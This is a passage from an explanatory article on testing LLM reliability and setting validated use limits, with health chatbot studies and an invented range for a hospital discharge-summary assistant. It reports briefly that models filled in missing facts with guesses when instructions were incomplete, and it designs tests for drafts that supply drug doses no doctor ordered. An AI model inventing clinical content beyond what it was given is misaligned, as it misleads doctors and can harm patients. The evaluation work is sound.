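OpenAI has since worked on the problem, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. A school deciding whether to let pupils use the chatbot would need to know which.

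### Right once or right every time

A single try can overstate a model's reliability, even when the complete question is in one message. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and to pass a group, a model had to try each variant four times and get all 16 answers right. The same five models passed 86% of the groups on average. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked lower, fell from 91% to 63%.

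If a model were right 97% of the time and every try were independent, it would pass only

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

of the groups. The real figure is higher because errors cluster, with a model failing some questions every time and others never. Clustering would be useful to someone writing a range if the hard questions had an obvious feature in common. But among the top 12 models, when a group caused any failure, usually only one of its four questions was responsible. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and had little trouble with the other three.

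This is a problem for written ranges in general. A limit such as "up to 40 metres" relies on similar inputs giving similar results, and these near-copies often gave different ones. The practical answer is to test many varied cases inside each limit, several times each, instead of a few typical ones.

The exam probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. People aren't perfectly consistent either. Individual human testers got 91% of the original questions right, but nobody asked them the same question four times.

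A range should also record the type of input and the reasoning setting used in testing. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving images, so a good result on text is weak evidence that a model will read charts or scans correctly. Users can often choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Group pass rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and two other leading models were 18 to 20 percentage points lower at low effort, so a test at the highest setting doesn't validate a model at lower settings.

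### The warning about health chatbots

People began using chatbots in medicine before anyone had defined a range for them. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* announced the 2026 ranking by ECRI, a US patient safety organisation. ECRI ranked this hazard first mainly because patients, clinicians and other staff increasingly use general chatbots that nobody has validated for health care and regulators don't treat as medical devices. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information. The chatbots' wrong answers also sound confident. ECRI received one stating that the return electrode used in electrosurgery could be placed over a patient's shoulder blade, advice that could have caused burns.

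ECRI acknowledges that chatbots can provide valuable help and doesn't call for a ban. It advises users to check answers with a knowledgeable source, and health systems to train clinicians and audit the tools regularly. The ranking draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and tests, but it doesn't estimate how many people chatbots have harmed. It also covers only general chatbots, and the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* notes that ECRI deliberately left out products built for health, such as ChatGPT Health.

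A product made for health can fail too. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, in which researchers compared its advice on 60 written cases with doctors' judgements. The chatbot did well on cases of medium urgency but underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overestimated that of 65% of non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

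*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the researchers made the chatbot choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions, which isn't how people use it. The objection is fair, but it shows only that the test conditions differed from normal use, not that the chatbot is safe in normal use.

A randomised study suggests that LLMs can perform worse in normal use than in tests. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to three LLMs, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, and a control group using whatever they normally would,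 mostly internet searches, did better than they did. The groups did not differ significantly in judging urgency. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Tests with simulated patients gave better results than tests with real people, and the simulated results predicted the real ones poorly.

The models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are several generations old. Better medical knowledge alone would not have helped much, though, because the models already scored 95% on their own and accuracy fell in their exchanges with users. Newer models may be better at asking users for missing information, which a new trial could test. All these studies used written cases, so they measure advice and decisions, not injuries or recoveries.

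In medicine, broad testing by developers helps find weak points but can't replace testing a particular use with the people who will use it. A hospital can combine Khlaaf's approach with the cautious one by writing a range for one application and blocking every other use until it has evidence. The developer of a public chatbot can't do this, but it can at least test the most common high-stakes uses with real people and in long conversations, and publish the results.

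### A range for a discharge-summary assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an LLM to draft *discharge summaries*, which it sends to patients' family doctors to explain what happened in hospital and what should happen next. The LLM would work from the patient's record, and the discharging doctor would check and sign each draft. The limits and figures below are invented.

| Condition | Limit | Evidence needed |
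|---|---|---|
| Language | Records and summaries in English | Past English records, plus proof that the software rejects records containing other languages |
| Length of record | Up to 30,000 words | Records of increasing length, with key facts at the start, middle and end |
| Specialty | General medicine and planned orthopaedic surgery | A separate sample of cases from each |
| Type of input | Typed notes and laboratory values; no scans, charts or handwriting | Proof that the software leaves images out; a separate test before anyone adds them |
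| Interaction | One request per draft, no conversation | Repeated drafts of the same record |
| Model | One named version at one effort setting | A full repeat of the tests after any change |
| Excluded decisions | Whether the patient can go home; any drug, dose or follow-up that a doctor has not ordered | Records with missing orders, to see whether the model fills them in |

The specialties need separate samples because a pooled sample may contain too few drafts from one of them to estimate its error rate well. Suppose reviewers find no serious error in 600 drafts, of which 540 come from general medicine and 60 from orthopaedics. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 0.5% overall but 5% for orthopaedics. With 300 drafts from each specialty and still no serious errors, the bound would be 1% for each.

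To set the length limit, the testers could take records of increasing length that each mention a penicillin allergy only once, and find the length at which drafts start to omit the allergy. They should have the model write several drafts from each record, because if it leaves out the allergy in one draft out of five, a test with a single draft has an 80% chance of missing the problem.

The ban on conversation is based on the experiments with split instructions. If a blood result arrives after the first draft, the software should build a new request from the whole updated record rather than let the doctor type "add the new potassium level". The new request resembles the single-message list, with which the models did nearly as well as with the original instruction. If the hospital later wants to allow corrections by chat, it should first compare corrected drafts with fresh ones from the same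 records.

The excluded decisions are the hardest to test, because a draft can look the same whether the model copied a doctor's decision or made its own. "Continue warfarin, 5 mg daily" is within the range if a doctor ordered it and outside if the model supplied the dose. The testers can delete the dose from 300 records and check whether each draft leaves a visible gap. This test matters because the models filled in missing facts with guesses when instructions were incomplete.

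Instructing the model to refuse other tasks is a weak control. Giving staff a button that produces a draft, with no text box, is safer because they cannot ask the assistant whether a patient is fit to go home. This limits a general-purpose model's inputs almost as much as those of a model built only to read scans.

Finally, the range includes how well doctors check the drafts before signing them. If 2% of 20,000 drafts a year contain a serious error and doctors catch three quarters of these, 100 faulty summaries leave the hospital each year. If doctors grow used to good drafts and catch only half, 200 do, even though the model hasn't changed. The hospital can measure the share doctors catch by planting errors in drafts for fictitious patients, at the start and again after six months.

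The hospital also needs to know how many serious errors doctors make in their own summaries, since 100 a year could be an improvement. Bean and colleagues cite studies in which raters judged clinical documents written by LLMs to be as good as doctors' or better. But a rater who sees only the finished summary can't tell that it leaves out an allergy. The hospital's reviewers should therefore compare both kinds of summary with the full record.
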